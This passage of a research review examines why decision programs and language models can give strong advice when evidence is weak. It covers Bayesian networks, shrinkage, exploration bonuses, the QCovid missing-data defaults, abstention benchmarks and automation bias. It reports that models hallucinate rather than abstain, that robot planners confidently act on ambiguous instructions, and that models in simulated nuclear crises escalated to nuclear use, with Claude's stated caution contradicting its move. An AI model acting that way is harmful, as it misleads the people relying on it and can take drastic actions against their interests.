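where *v* is the variance of the gap across the plausible weights. Far out, *g* grows with distance and *v* with distance squared, so the ratio levels off and confidence stops short of 100%. The correction never changes which class the network prefers.

But a limit below 100% can still be high. If the standard deviation of the gap is as large as the gap itself, confidence levels off at 83%, and if it is half as large, at 96%. The same three researchers addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding a component whose variance grows with the cube of distance. The ratio of the gap to its standard deviation then falls towards zero, and the network becomes maximally uncertain.

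Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, proved that a single growing input is enough to cause the problem, even if the others stay ordinary. They then tested the problem on real patients, with time as the growing input. They trained models on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, then applied them to later scans. For a standard network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points within the training period, 52 for scans from 2016 to 2022 and 55 for scans from 2023 onwards. A Bayesian last layer reduced the last two figures to 38 and 34. A model that also used each patient's own history reduced them to 22 and 28, and adding a Bayesian last layer to that model brought both down to 18.

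These figures need some caution because the later test sets held only 92 and 11 scans, and the researchers set the strength of the Bayesian correction partly with out-of-period data, which a hospital would not have for years. A large gap between confidence and accuracy also does not prove an inversion. In Hoffmann and Klein's simulation, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% and the gap reached 64 points, so average confidence far from the data cannot have been above 78%. Confidence may not have risen there, although its failure to fall with accuracy is still a problem for a doctor relying on it.

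#### Evidence that networks often become more cautious

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the opposite often happens with images and text. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the trained weights poorly, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network.

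The two results are compatible because Hein's theorem concerns inputs whose values keep growing, whereas most of Kang's inputs had unfamiliar content but ordinary values. A risk model that takes age, time and laboratory values therefore seems more exposed to the effect Hein describes than one that reads scans. Even the cautious drift Kang describes may be unsafe, depending on the constant it ends at. For the infection program, that constant would be close to the base rate, so an unusual patient would get the same advice as one whose blood sample was lost.

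It is also hard to detect from medical records that a patient is unlike those in the training data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested many uncertainty methods on groups of such patients, and almost none gave convincing results. Checking the inputs directly may be less elegant but more dependable. NHS Digital, which ran data systems for England's health service, used a risk model called QCovid in 2021. According to its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, it gave no score to anyone under 19 or over 100, because QCovid was not designed for them, and treated any body mass index above 47 as 47. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes BoneXpert, a program that reads bone age from X-rays and automatically checks whether each image is within its limits. The check rejected no more than 0.4% of images.

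A proof, laboratory tests and tests on stored patient records all support this mechanism, but none of the networks studied was advising doctors at the time.

### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

A program can also favour what it knows least about even when all its estimates are unbiased. Suppose it compares three treatments, each truly worth 100 points to the patient, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The program recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, which is usually one with a positive error. On average, the recommended treatment is estimated to be worth about 108.5 points.

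In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and argued that it may be one reason decision-makers distrust the analyses they commission. The effect can occur without any mistake in the estimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimism from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages.

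The bias shrinks when one option really is better. If the three treatments are worth 90, 100 and 110, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 5.4 points on average and is the best treatment 73% of the time. If they are 20 points apart instead of 10, the average shortfall is 2.1 points and the choice is right 92% of the time. These figures follow Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced wrong numbers in the original 2006 paper. That paper put the first shortfall at only 2.2 points, so anyone who relies on its figures will underestimate the problem.

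When some estimates are noisier than others, a program that picks the highest estimate tends to favor the noisier ones. Suppose ten treatments are all worth 100. The program has plenty of data on nine of them, with an error of 5, and little on the tenth, with an error of 20. Since all ten are equally good, a fair choice would pick the tenth 10% of the time, but the program picks it about 36% of the time, because only that estimate can easily reach 115 or 120. When the tenth is picked, its estimate also tends to be well above the others, so the program recommends the least-studied treatment more strongly as well as more often.

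#### Shrinkage

The correction is to pull each estimate towards what was plausible before the data came in, and to pull harder on the noisy ones. Suppose that comparable treatments have an average value of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. This is the prior. The corrected value is

100 + *w* × (estimate − 100), where *w* = 10² / (10² + error²).

One treatment has an estimate of 130 with an error of 20. Its weight *w* is 100/500, or 0.2, so its corrected value is 106. Another has an estimate of 115 with an error of 5. Its weight is 100/125, or 0.8, so its corrected value is 112. The program should recommend the second treatment, even though the first had a raw estimate 15 points higher. If all the errors were the same size, shrinkage would make the estimated benefits more modest without changing the ranking.

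Smith and Winkler call this disciplined scepticism. If the prior is right, the corrected value is the average true value of treatments with that estimate and error, so choosing the highest one no longer leads to disappointment on average. A wrong prior weakens this guarantee. For the three treatments all worth exactly 100, a program that assumed a spread of 10 would correct only half the bias and still predict 104.2 for the treatment it chose.

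The prior's average matters even more, because a poorly known treatment gets most of its corrected value from it. In the example with estimates of 130 and 115, the treatment with less data ranks first again if the prior average is above 110. A company that uses an optimistic average for "treatments like this one" would therefore still favor the option with the least data, despite applying the correction.

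The best correction also depends on what the user needs. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for choosing an option differs from the best method for estimating how good the chosen option is. A doctor choosing between two drugs mostly needs to rank them correctly, whereas a hospital budgeting for the chosen drug needs an accurate estimate of how good it is.

There is evidence of this bias in real decisions, though not from a medical adviser. Companies test product changes in randomised experiments and launch the ones that seem to work. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the experiments chosen for launch often have inflated estimates, particularly when they are too small to measure the effect well. At Meta, where they work, their version of shrinkage, which adjusts to each experiment and is less sensitive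 to a wrong prior, reduced the bias more than existing methods did. The paper does not measure how often people launched a poorly tested change in place of a well-tested one.

### Bonuses for uncertainty

Some recommenders favour uncertain options by design, to collect data on them. A video service learns whether someone likes romantic films only by showing them some. If it always shows the current favourite, it collects data only on that favourite. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes this as a closed feedback loop, in which the system and the user reinforce each other's choices.

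The usual method is an upper confidence bound, which scores each option by its estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose users liked one video in about half of 25 showings, so its estimate is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. They liked another in 360 of 600 showings, so its estimate is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the margin is two standard deviations, the first video scores 0.70 and the second 0.64, so the service shows the first.

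This makes sense as an experiment. If users keep liking the first video half the time, its margin shrinks, and after 27 more showings its score falls below 0.64. By then the service has given up 0.10 expected likes per showing, or 2.7 in total, to find out that the second video is probably better. If the first video had turned out to be excellent, every later user would have benefited.

Ranking an option higher because little is known about it makes much less sense as advice. A user who sees the first video in a list headed "best for you" will take its rank as a judgment of quality, but the video is there because the service has little data on it. With a film, the user risks a dull evening. If the infection program ranked antibiotics this way, today's patient would bear the risk of an experiment that benefits later patients, which is why medicine requires consent for trials.

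Such bonuses are already in use. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) adds one to a video recommender that counts how often it has shown each topic to a user, with a setting for how aggressively to explore. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* reports large live experiments with a related method. Both papers treat exploration as a way to learn, so they document the inversion but not any harm to people who took a boosted rank for advice, which is inferred here from the arithmetic of the bonus.

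The simplest correction is to keep two scores, one for deciding what to try and one for telling the user what is best. Ranking by the mean already puts the second video above the first. A lower confidence bound also subtracts the margin from the mean. With a margin of two standard deviations, the first video scores 0.30 and the second 0.56.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) uses both bounds in a theoretical model where the user explores too. The user keeps an interval around the average reward from each option and decides whether to accept what the system recommends. This seems more honest, because the person taking the risk chooses to take it.

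But ranking by the lower bound also introduces a bias, because it penalizes uncertainty. A video with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would score 0.50 and rank below the one at 0.56, although it is probably better. If the service used only lower bounds, it might never show that video often enough to find out. When the score measures a danger, the upper bound becomes the cautious one. For example, recommending antibiotics whenever the upper bound of the infection risk is high is a version of the worst-case rule. A designer therefore has to check what a high score means before calling either bound cautious.

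### Missing data and a fixed threshold

A risk formula needs a number for every input. When a blood result is missing, the software must either fill in a value or give no answer, and many programs fill in a value. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) explains that a linear model then implicitly treats the filled-in value as correct, while a decision tree may send the patient down a default branch. The formula still produces a risk, and a fixed threshold turns it into a recommendation. Both look ordinary, so the doctor can't tell from them that the blood result was missing.

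The most common filler for a missing value is the average, which can bias the estimated risk. Suppose the infection program uses a blood marker that is high in a quarter of patients, and one patient's risk would be 40% with a high marker and 2% with a low one. If nobody has measured the marker, the correct risk is a quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 2%, or 11.5%, which is above the treatment threshold of 10%. A logistic formula given the average marker value returns less than 5%, because its curve is not a straight line, so the program does not recommend treatment when it should.

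Filling in missing items with cautious values has the opposite effect. Suppose a patient's risk of infection is 4% when three unrecorded items all have their usual values, and the program replaces each missing item with a value that multiplies the odds of infection by 1.5. The estimated risk is 5.9% with one item missing, 8.6% with two, and 12.3% with all three. The program now recommends antibiotics because the items are missing. Each missing item strengthens the recommendation, regardless of the patient's condition.

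#### The QCovid defaults

This happened in a national system in February 2021, when NHS Digital ran QCovid on central health records to find people at high risk from COVID-19 and add them to England's Shielded Patient List. The Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm* records that the health service advised these people to shield, by staying at home and avoiding contact, and gave them priority for vaccination. The risk thresholds were a 0.5% chance of catching and dying of the virus, and ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

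When a record lacked a person's sex or ethnicity, the software used the value with the highest risk. It replaced a missing BMI with 31, which counts as obese, and a missing postcode with average deprivation. NHS Digital acknowledges that this was likely to overestimate some people's risk and that some may have been advised to shield because of it.

*Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), reports that about 430,000 patients had at least one default value and that the exercise added 1.7 million people to the list. NHS Digital told Pulse that one default alone was "highly unlikely" to put anyone over the threshold. The number of people who would have stayed off the list with complete records is therefore probably well below 430,000, but neither Pulse nor NHS Digital's own page gives it. They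 also explain the BMI figure of 31 differently. Pulse attributes it to the higher risk of obese patients, while NHS Digital's page describes it as the midpoint of the available population data.

The health department chose this inversion deliberately, on clinical advice, so as not to leave out people in danger. NHS Digital published the defaults and noted in each GP record whether it had used one, which is much better than hiding them. Whether the choice was right depends on the action. Vaccinating someone earlier does little harm if they turn out to be at low risk, so a doubtful estimate could easily justify it. Months of isolation do much more harm, yet the same threshold triggered both. The service later allowed some women who had had diabetes in pregnancy to leave the shielding list and keep their earlier vaccination, which suggests that it could have separated the two from the start.

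NHS Digital had added people directly to save time and spare GPs work, but GPs told Pulse that they received many calls from worried patients and spent hours correcting lists. Some of these problems came from other coding errors, not from the defaults.

#### Better ways to handle a gap

A program can first check whether a missing value matters by running the formula with each plausible value and seeing whether the recommendation changes. In the marker example it does, because 2% is below the threshold and 40% is above it, so the program should request the blood test. If nobody can do the test in time, the program can use the weighted average of 11.5% and show the doctor that the marker is missing. For QCovid, this would have meant asking people for their weight or ethnicity before advising them to stay at home, though that would have taken time during an epidemic.

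Developers can also train a separate formula for each combination of available inputs, so that the program never has to fill in a missing value. The main difficulty, as Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, is that the number of formulas doubles with every input. A model with 20 inputs would need more than a million, and many combinations would have too few patients to train on. A less demanding method is to predict the missing value from the patient's other measurements, but a single predicted value still doesn't show how uncertain it is.

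However a program handles missing data, developers have to test it with the gaps it will have in use. Using simulations and records of lung surgery, Tsvetanova and colleagues found that if a model will run on incomplete records, developers need to fill the gaps the same way when building and testing it. Many common combinations of methods gave biased estimates of how well the model would perform. A hospital that tests its program only on patients with complete records may find that it works well but still learn almost nothing about its advice for patients whose blood results are missing.

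## Do language models become more assertive when they are unsure?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, for advice on symptoms, contracts and much else. The programs in the previous section used a fixed rule to turn a number into advice. A language model also generates the wording, so it can present the same weak evidence as "this might be an infection" or "this is an infection".

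People often confuse three complaints about language models: that they are overconfident, that they answer when they should abstain, and that their advice gets stronger as their uncertainty rises.

Suppose a language model advises doctors on infections and gives firm advice for 90% of familiar patients. For unusual patients, it is right only half the time. If it gives firm advice for 70% of unusual patients, it is overconfident, but its wording still changes in the right direction. If it does so for 90% of them, the doctor cannot tell from its wording which kind of patient this is. The model becomes more assertive when unsure only if the figure is above 90%. A model that never abstains could fit any of these descriptions.

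Researchers have found plenty of evidence that language models are overconfident and fail to abstain, but much less evidence that they become more assertive as they become less sure. Two careful experiments found that models expressed less certainty, or answered less often, when they were less sure.

A language model's uncertainty is also hard to measure. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers often treat a low probability for the chosen answer as a sign of uncertainty. They may also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. But a model can give the same answer every time, with high probability, to a question that nobody could answer. Some of the most informative tests therefore build the uncertainty into the question, for instance by removing a fact needed to answer it.

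### Overconfidence in words and in numbers

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 short stories, each followed by a yes/no question. In one story, someone has hidden a stamp in one of three cases. If the story rules out two cases, the model should say that the stamp is in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should express doubt. The evidence settled the question in 150 stories and left it open in 300.

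The model consistently expressed certainty when the evidence settled the question. When the evidence left it open, the model's rate of wrongly expressing certainty depended on the answer format. It was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", and in 27% when it was instructed to answer "I don't know" if it could not tell. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of the open cases.

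The model was therefore overconfident in all three formats, although its certainty fell in each when evidence was missing. The certainty it expressed in words fell a lot, so a user could learn something from a "might". Its scores changed so little that a user could learn almost nothing from a 5. This may be partly because the prompt asked for the score alone, so the model had to rate its confidence in an answer it had not given.

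The researchers also used a tool that splits the network's internal activity into separate features, and identified the twenty that did most to produce words like "might". When they suppressed these features on stories where the model had rightly expressed doubt, the doubt disappeared from all of its answers. Suppressing the twenty main certainty features left the model certain in every case. The model seems to express certainty by default unless a small set of features overrides it. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain answers given in words and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of 241 given as scores.

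If other models work the same way, an unfamiliar case could easily get the same confident prose as a familiar one, because nothing in it triggers the override. Readers then couldn't judge the model's uncertainty from its wording, but the model wouldn't be getting more assertive as its uncertainty rose. However, Qwen3-4B is small and ran without written reasoning, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite studies in which larger model size and step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence.

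Commercial models have had similar problems. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% in the confidence levels these models stated. They also cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

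Some of this probably comes from training. Developers often use human ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then reward the language model for answers with high predicted ratings. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which plain statements got higher predicted ratings than statements with words like "certainly", and hedged statements got negative ones. A model trained on such ratings would learn to leave out "might". However, an earlier study they cite found that confidence stated as a number became better calibrated after this kind of training.

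### Why guessing pays

Grading can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models that hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements, to students facing hard exam questions. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

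Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. On a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better even when *p* is 0.01. If a wrong answer lost *k* points, the same rule as for antibiotics would apply, and answering would be better only when *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of nine points, the model should abstain below 0.9. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, which treats a wrong answer as harmless.

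Grading is only part of the explanation. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model that learns to imitate text will produce some false statements wherever it cannot distinguish them from true ones, and grading then gives developers little reason to train it not to guess. They therefore propose changing how the dominant benchmarks score uncertain answers. Adding another hallucination test would do less, because the other tests would still reward guessing.

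This account explains why a model might answer every question, and so give advice just as often when it is less certain, but not why its advice would get stronger. For that, training would have to reward confident wording more on hard questions than on easy ones. Human raters might do this by accident, since they can check an easy answer but may judge a hard one partly by how it sounds. This is a conjecture, and the research that Ulmer and colleagues describe points to a general preference for confident wording, not to one that grows with difficulty.

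### Answering when the model should abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets to see whether they would abstain from answering questions that rested on a false premise, left out a necessary detail or had no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers.

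In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge on more than 40 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

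Leading models now differ widely on this measure. At the beginning of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. If two models each got 60 of 100 questions right, a model with a 59% rate would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, compared with one or two for a model with a 4% rate.

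This wide gap suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and is not a fixed limit of the technology. OpenAI's models have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 51% in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later 59% does not necessarily mean OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

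The hallucination rate cannot show that a model is more assertive when it is unsure. A model has, by definition, attempted every question it got right, so it cannot have attempted a larger share of the questions it did not get right. The rate also ignores wording, so "possibly 1987" and "definitely 1987" count as the same wrong answer.

#### Robots that act on unclear instructions

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested models that plan a robot's movements from a picture. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, combines 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that the robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions name an object that is not in the picture. Others are ambiguous about which object they mean, contradict themselves or require a sense of smell.

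The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions, and GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9%. A request for clarification counted as abstaining. Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of these 420 ambiguous instructions.

More reasoning mostly made GPT-5.4 Mini worse at abstaining. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning, 14.8% with low reasoning, 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. The pattern varied by type of instruction. When a task needed a sense that the robot lacked, a little reasoning raised abstention from 25.6% to 40.9%, but a lot of reasoning lowered it to 24.7%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that further reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround instead of recognising that the task is impossible.

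When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it often turned a doubtful instruction into a definite plan. In 964 cases it picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 702 it treated an uncertain object as clearly identified, and in 430 it invented one, such as a red card next to a box. In another 188 it proposed squeezing or lifting something to learn a property the robot could not sense. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into groups.

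RoboAbstention doesn't show that uncertainty made the models' plans firmer, because it contains no clear instructions for comparison. A precise action in response to a vague instruction looks like an inversion, but GPT-5.4 would presumably have produced an equally precise plan for "pick up the red bowl" with only one red bowl on the table. The results do show that models often ignored the uncertainty. Some of these failures may be harmless. If there are two red bowls and a mistake wastes a few seconds, picking one up may be more useful than asking.

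The default prompt told the models to be concise and "action-oriented" and did not mention abstaining. Adding a rule that allowed abstention, along with some examples, raised the abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Those gains are impressive for such a simple change, but the benchmark has no valid instructions, so a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the more cautious models would still carry out a valid request, such as fetching a cup. Planning for a robot also differs from advising a person, who can notice a mistake before acting. Audits of healthcare agents, covered in a later section, come closer to advising a person.

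### Models do use their own confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that, despite these failures, language models contain useful information about their own uncertainty, and that this information affects whether they answer.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy. Then they asked the same questions again and added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each ten-point fall in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly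 as question difficulty or the other features they tested.

To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated how its activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it furthest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it furthest towards high confidence. It therefore gave fewer answers when its confidence was lower, which is the opposite of becoming more assertive when unsure.

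But GPT-4o did not choose well which questions to skip. When it could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, whereas skipping questions at random would have left it at about 63.7%. The recorded probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. A designer who withheld the answers with the lowest probabilities would probably have done much better than the model did.

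The prompt mattered here as well. The researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of questions, so they left it out of their analysis. In a later experiment, they told each model to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Gemma largely did not follow the first version of this instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

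*AbstentionBench* and RoboAbstention are compatible with these results because a model can hold information about its uncertainty and still answer, particularly if nothing in the prompt invites it to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal activity reflected whether a problem had a solution, but that the models often failed to tell the user when it had none. A later section describes design methods for getting this information to the user.

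### Evidence on inversion

An older study, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), may be relevant to claims that models say more when they know less. The researchers asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, told them to be as concise as possible, and classed any response over three tokens as verbose. GPT-4's responses were verbose about half the time. Verbose responses were associated with higher uncertainty on all five datasets. The researchers measured uncertainty from token probabilities for open models and from repeated answers for closed ones. On questions about research papers, verbose responses also scored about 28 points lower than concise ones.

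These models wrote longer responses when they were less sure, but longer responses do not necessarily give stronger advice. Some of the verbose responses were vague, such as "very large" as the size of a dataset, and others listed several possible answers. The researchers compare this behaviour to human hesitation. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, bronchitis or possibly heart failure" gets weaker advice than one who reads "pneumonia". The study links uncertainty to length in models from 2024, but provides little evidence about whether uncertainty made them more assertive.

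Ulmer and colleagues studied assertive wording more directly. They asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while the models played different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. They then checked whether strengthening words such as "certainly" accompanied right answers and hedges such as "might" accompanied wrong ones.

Their measure was Yule's Y, a standard statistic for how closely two yes/no properties go together. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of right and wrong answers with strengthening words, and *c* and *d* the numbers of right and wrong answers with hedges. Then

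Y = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*)).

If a model strengthens 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedges 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, Y is 0.6. If the right and wrong counts are swapped, Y is −0.6. Across models and roles, results ranged from perfect use of these words to negative values, which mean that the model strengthened a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The same model could do well in one role and badly in another on identical questions.

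Of these results, the negative values come closest to an inversion, but there are reasons for caution. Ulmer and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how uncertain the models were. A model may have little uncertainty about a wrong answer if its training data repeat a popular myth. The roles also put social pressure on the models, which may have affected their wording more than uncertainty did.

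Yule's Y can also be misleading when a model rarely hedges. Suppose a model strengthens 99 answers, of which 95 are right, and hedges one answer, which is also right. No hedged answer is wrong, so *d* is zero and Y is −1, the worst possible value, because of that one answer. Readers therefore need to check the counts behind the most negative results before treating them as inversions.

A better test compares questions that differ only in how much evidence they give. Mazzaccara and colleagues did this with their stories, and the model's certainty fell when the evidence was missing. This result counts against inversion, but it comes from one small model solving simple puzzles. A large model advising on an unusual patient could behave differently.

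### Drastic choices in simulated nuclear crises

Most of these tests concern how often a model answers or how firmly it words the answer, but a recommendation can also be strong in the sense that it calls for drastic action. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, examined drastic choices by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn of the 21 games, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

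At least one side used nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* wrongly describes the 95% as nuclear strikes in its opening. Actual use was still common, with Claude using tactical nuclear weapons or going further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a model chose it deliberately only once.

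All of Payne's games involved uncertainty. Neither side could see the other's move before choosing its own, and there was a small chance that an accident would replace a chosen action with a more violent one. Payne ran no games without these features for comparison, so the high rate of nuclear signalling can't show that uncertainty made the models choose more drastic actions.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Its typical peak on the escalation scale was 175 without a deadline, in the range for nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, above the level for threatening a strategic strike. As Payne points out, the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of this change. A deadline is also different from missing information, because a player who is about to lose for good has a reason to gamble even with perfect knowledge of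 the opponent.

The models were also playing to win, not advising someone else, so the games bear only indirectly on decision-support systems. Still, one of Claude's moves is a warning against judging advice by its wording. Claude wrote in its assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn it escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack, which was among the most drastic actions available.

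Researchers could also use this set-up to test properly for inversion, because the models predicted the opponent's action and stated their confidence before each move. Comparing moves made in similar positions could show whether the least confident predictions came before the most drastic actions.

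## How do people respond to wrong or doubtful machine advice?

A system that recommends most strongly when it is most uncertain does little harm if its users notice and discount the advice. Two opposite tendencies affect whether they do. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's cue, or to do nothing when it gives none, without checking the evidence, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment.

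Most of the experiments below gave people advice that was wrong or had no real basis, then counted how many followed it. The results range from 4% to 86%, partly because the percentages are shares of very different things. None of the experiments made advice firmer as the evidence for it got weaker, so they bear on inversion only indirectly.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s. The bias can cause commission errors, such as following a misleading flight director, and omission errors, such as missing a stall because no warning sounded.

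According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), Skitka, Mosier and a colleague reported in 2000 that people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy. So automation bias seems to depend partly on what people expect to be held accountable for.

The problem also occurs outside cockpits and in systems that don't use AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how a faulty accounting system led the UK Post Office to wrongfully prosecute 736 sub-postmasters. Officials believed the system despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

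In medicine, researchers often count how many correct judgments become wrong after a computer gives wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which this happened at rates of 6% to 11%, and another which found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

Reliable systems can make the problem worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This matters for inversion because, if the infection program is right about nearly every familiar patient, doctors will learn to trust it and may still do so when an unusual patient arrives.

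### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions each about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's answers were almost always wrong. The set-up resembles a case where a system answers with almost no evidence.

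In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using stored wrong answers. This time, people without the model declined 44% and people with access declined 3%. That was the largest drop in the series, but the pattern was the same in the other experiments. In every experiment, people with access to AI declined an average of 8% of questions or fewer.

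The best-known accuracy figures, 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, come from different participants. They combine the last three experiments and cover only people who were not paid for accuracy. If these percentages are out of all six questions, as the researchers' definition suggests, wrong answers rose steeply with AI. In the fourth experiment, participants without accuracy pay or AI declined 32% of questions and got 28% right, leaving 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2% and got 11% right, leaving 87% wrong.

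Access to AI also made people much worse at judging how much they knew. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI had an average confidence of 76 and were right 10% of the time.

#### The effect of paying for accuracy

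In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with AI got 14% to 17% of questions right, compared with 7% to 11% for unpaid ones. When participants could choose whether to consult the model, the paid ones did so somewhat less often than the unpaid ones. But paid participants still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of questions.

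Overconfidence may explain why the money did not help more. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so they thought answering was worth the risk. The money gave them a reason to be careful, but they greatly overestimated their chances of being right.

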